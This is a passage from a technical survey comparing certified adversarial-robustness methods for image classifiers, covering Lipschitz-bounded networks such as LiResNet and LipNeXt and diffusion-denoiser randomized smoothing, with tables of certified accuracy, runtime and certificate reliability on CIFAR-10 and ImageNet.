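| CHORD LiResNet (2023) | 87.0% | 78.1% | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 87.2% | 78.3% | 52.3% | 40.7% |
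| LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

All the CIFAR-10 results and the two middle ImageNet results use extra training images from diffusion models. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) introduced CHORD LiResNet, which adds large fully connected layers with orthogonal weights. An orthogonal matrix leaves every Euclidean length unchanged, so the product bound loses little accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which is trained with a loss that puts less emphasis on images whose margins are already large and more on the rest.

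Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to two billion weights. They prove that a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions and mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels sideways or up and down. Going from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy on ImageNet only from 40.3% to 41.2%. BRONet had certified 37.6% with 86 million weights and no generated images.

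### Diffusion models as a source of training images

The jump between the first two rows of that table shows one way to combine the families. A diffusion model, which is a trained denoiser, can generate training images for a Lipschitz-bounded network instead of cleaning inputs. With CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 69.2% with real images alone, 75.4% with generated images alone and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one.

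Hu and colleagues doubt that the generated images are better than real ones. They think the generated images help because they are easier to classify. A network with a tight Lipschitz bound struggles to fit even its training set and wastes capacity on odd or ambiguous photographs. Adding generated images makes those photographs a smaller share of the set. Generating more images may not be a lasting solution. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so every further gain needs twice as many images as the last.

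The comparison with other CIFAR-10 networks is not entirely fair. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images filtered its output. This filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, so it explains little of the gain.

### Both routes at the same radius

The table compares diffusion denoisers with the Lipschitz-bounded networks tested at the same radius. Each entry again uses the settings that did best at that radius, so clean accuracy changes from row to row.

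| Images and radius | Defence | Certified | Clean | Extra training data | Passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser, BEiT classifier | 54.3% | 77.1% | Larger image collections | 10,000 |
| | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% | None | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Diffusion denoiser, vision transformer | 79.3% | 91.2% | Larger image collection | 100,000 |
| | Diffusion denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 76.7% | 85.9% | None | 100,000 |
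| | CHORD LiResNet | 69.5% | 87.0% | Generated images | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser, vision transformer | 65.5% | 91.2% | Larger image collection | 100,000 |
| | Diffusion denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 63.8% | 85.9% | None | 100,000 |
| | CHORD LiResNet | 52.2% | 74.3% | Generated images | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser, vision transformer | 35.5% | 81.5% | Larger image collection | 100,000 |
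| | Diffusion denoiser, Wide-ResNet | 36.4% | 74.5% | None | 100,000 |
| | CHORD LiResNet | 35.1% | 68.1% | Generated images | 1 |

The denoisers certify more images in every comparison, although their lead on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 is about one point. LipNeXt probably still certifies fewer images than the denoisers at 0.5, because its best CIFAR-10 network certified 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42, and certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows.

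On ImageNet the gap is much wider, starting with clean accuracy. Smoothing works with any classifier, so Carlini and colleagues could start from one that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. A Lipschitz-bounded network must use layers with known constants, which rules out ordinary self-attention because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues tried transformers with modified attention and found them less certifiable than LiResNet.

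Lipschitz-bounded networks certify each image far faster than denoisers with smoothing. The ImageNet denoiser and classifier together took 1.5 seconds per noisy copy, so a certificate from 10,000 copies would take about four hours on one graphics processor. For CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies took about two minutes. LiResNet certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute, whereas the smoothing result for ImageNet is based on a sample of 1,000 images because smoothing is so slow. A smoothed prediction without a certificate is much faster and may need only about ten copies.

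Even with a lighter classifier and no diffusion model, certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 images with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 hours of processor time. It proposes a second network that predicts the outcome of the vote, and a calibration step that keeps the predicted radii valid with high probability.

### How far each guarantee can be trusted

A smoothing certificate carries a small risk of error because the defender estimates the vote from a sample. At the usual setting, the chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1% per image. Hu and colleagues consider even this unacceptable where security is critical, but a defender can reduce this risk with little loss of radius. If all 10,000 sampled votes agree, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the largest certifiable radius only from $3.2\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$. The running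 time is a more serious drawback.

Margin certificates are deterministic, but they are valid only if the program computes the Lipschitz constant correctly. Power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below, so stopping too early gives too small a constant and too large a certified radius. If the true constant is 1 and the program reports 0.9, a margin of 0.5 appears to certify a radius of 0.39 instead of 0.35. Lai and colleagues say that two popular ways of building orthogonal layers rely on approximations that can violate the Lipschitz bound, and their own layer uses an exact formula.

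Such errors can be severe. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method on which LiResNet builds. The theorem was sound, but the code did not meet its assumptions. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

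### The size of the certified changes

These radii are small compared with the perturbations in most attack tests. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. That is 43 times the radius of 36/255 and six times the radius of 1.0.

A Euclidean certificate also gives a guarantee for the maximum norm. For an image with $d$ values, a Euclidean radius of $R$ covers every maximum-norm perturbation of size $\varepsilon \le R/\sqrt d$. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting smoothing certificates this way can match the best certified results for the maximum norm. The table applies this conversion to the radii above.

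| Euclidean radius | Covered change per value, CIFAR-10 | Covered change per value, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

If the attacker may alter every value, LipNeXt's 41.2% on ImageNet thus guarantees stability only against changes of less than 0.1/255 per value. The diffusion denoiser's 13.1% at a radius of 3.0 covers changes of 2/255 per value, half the usual limit. An attacker who alters fewer values can change each one more within the same radius. For example, a radius of 0.5 covers moving a single colour value by half its full range.

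On CIFAR-10 under the Euclidean norm, certificates and attack tests cover perturbations of the same size. At a radius of 0.5, the limit RobustBench uses, the Wide-ResNet behind a diffusion denoiser had a certified accuracy of 63.8%.
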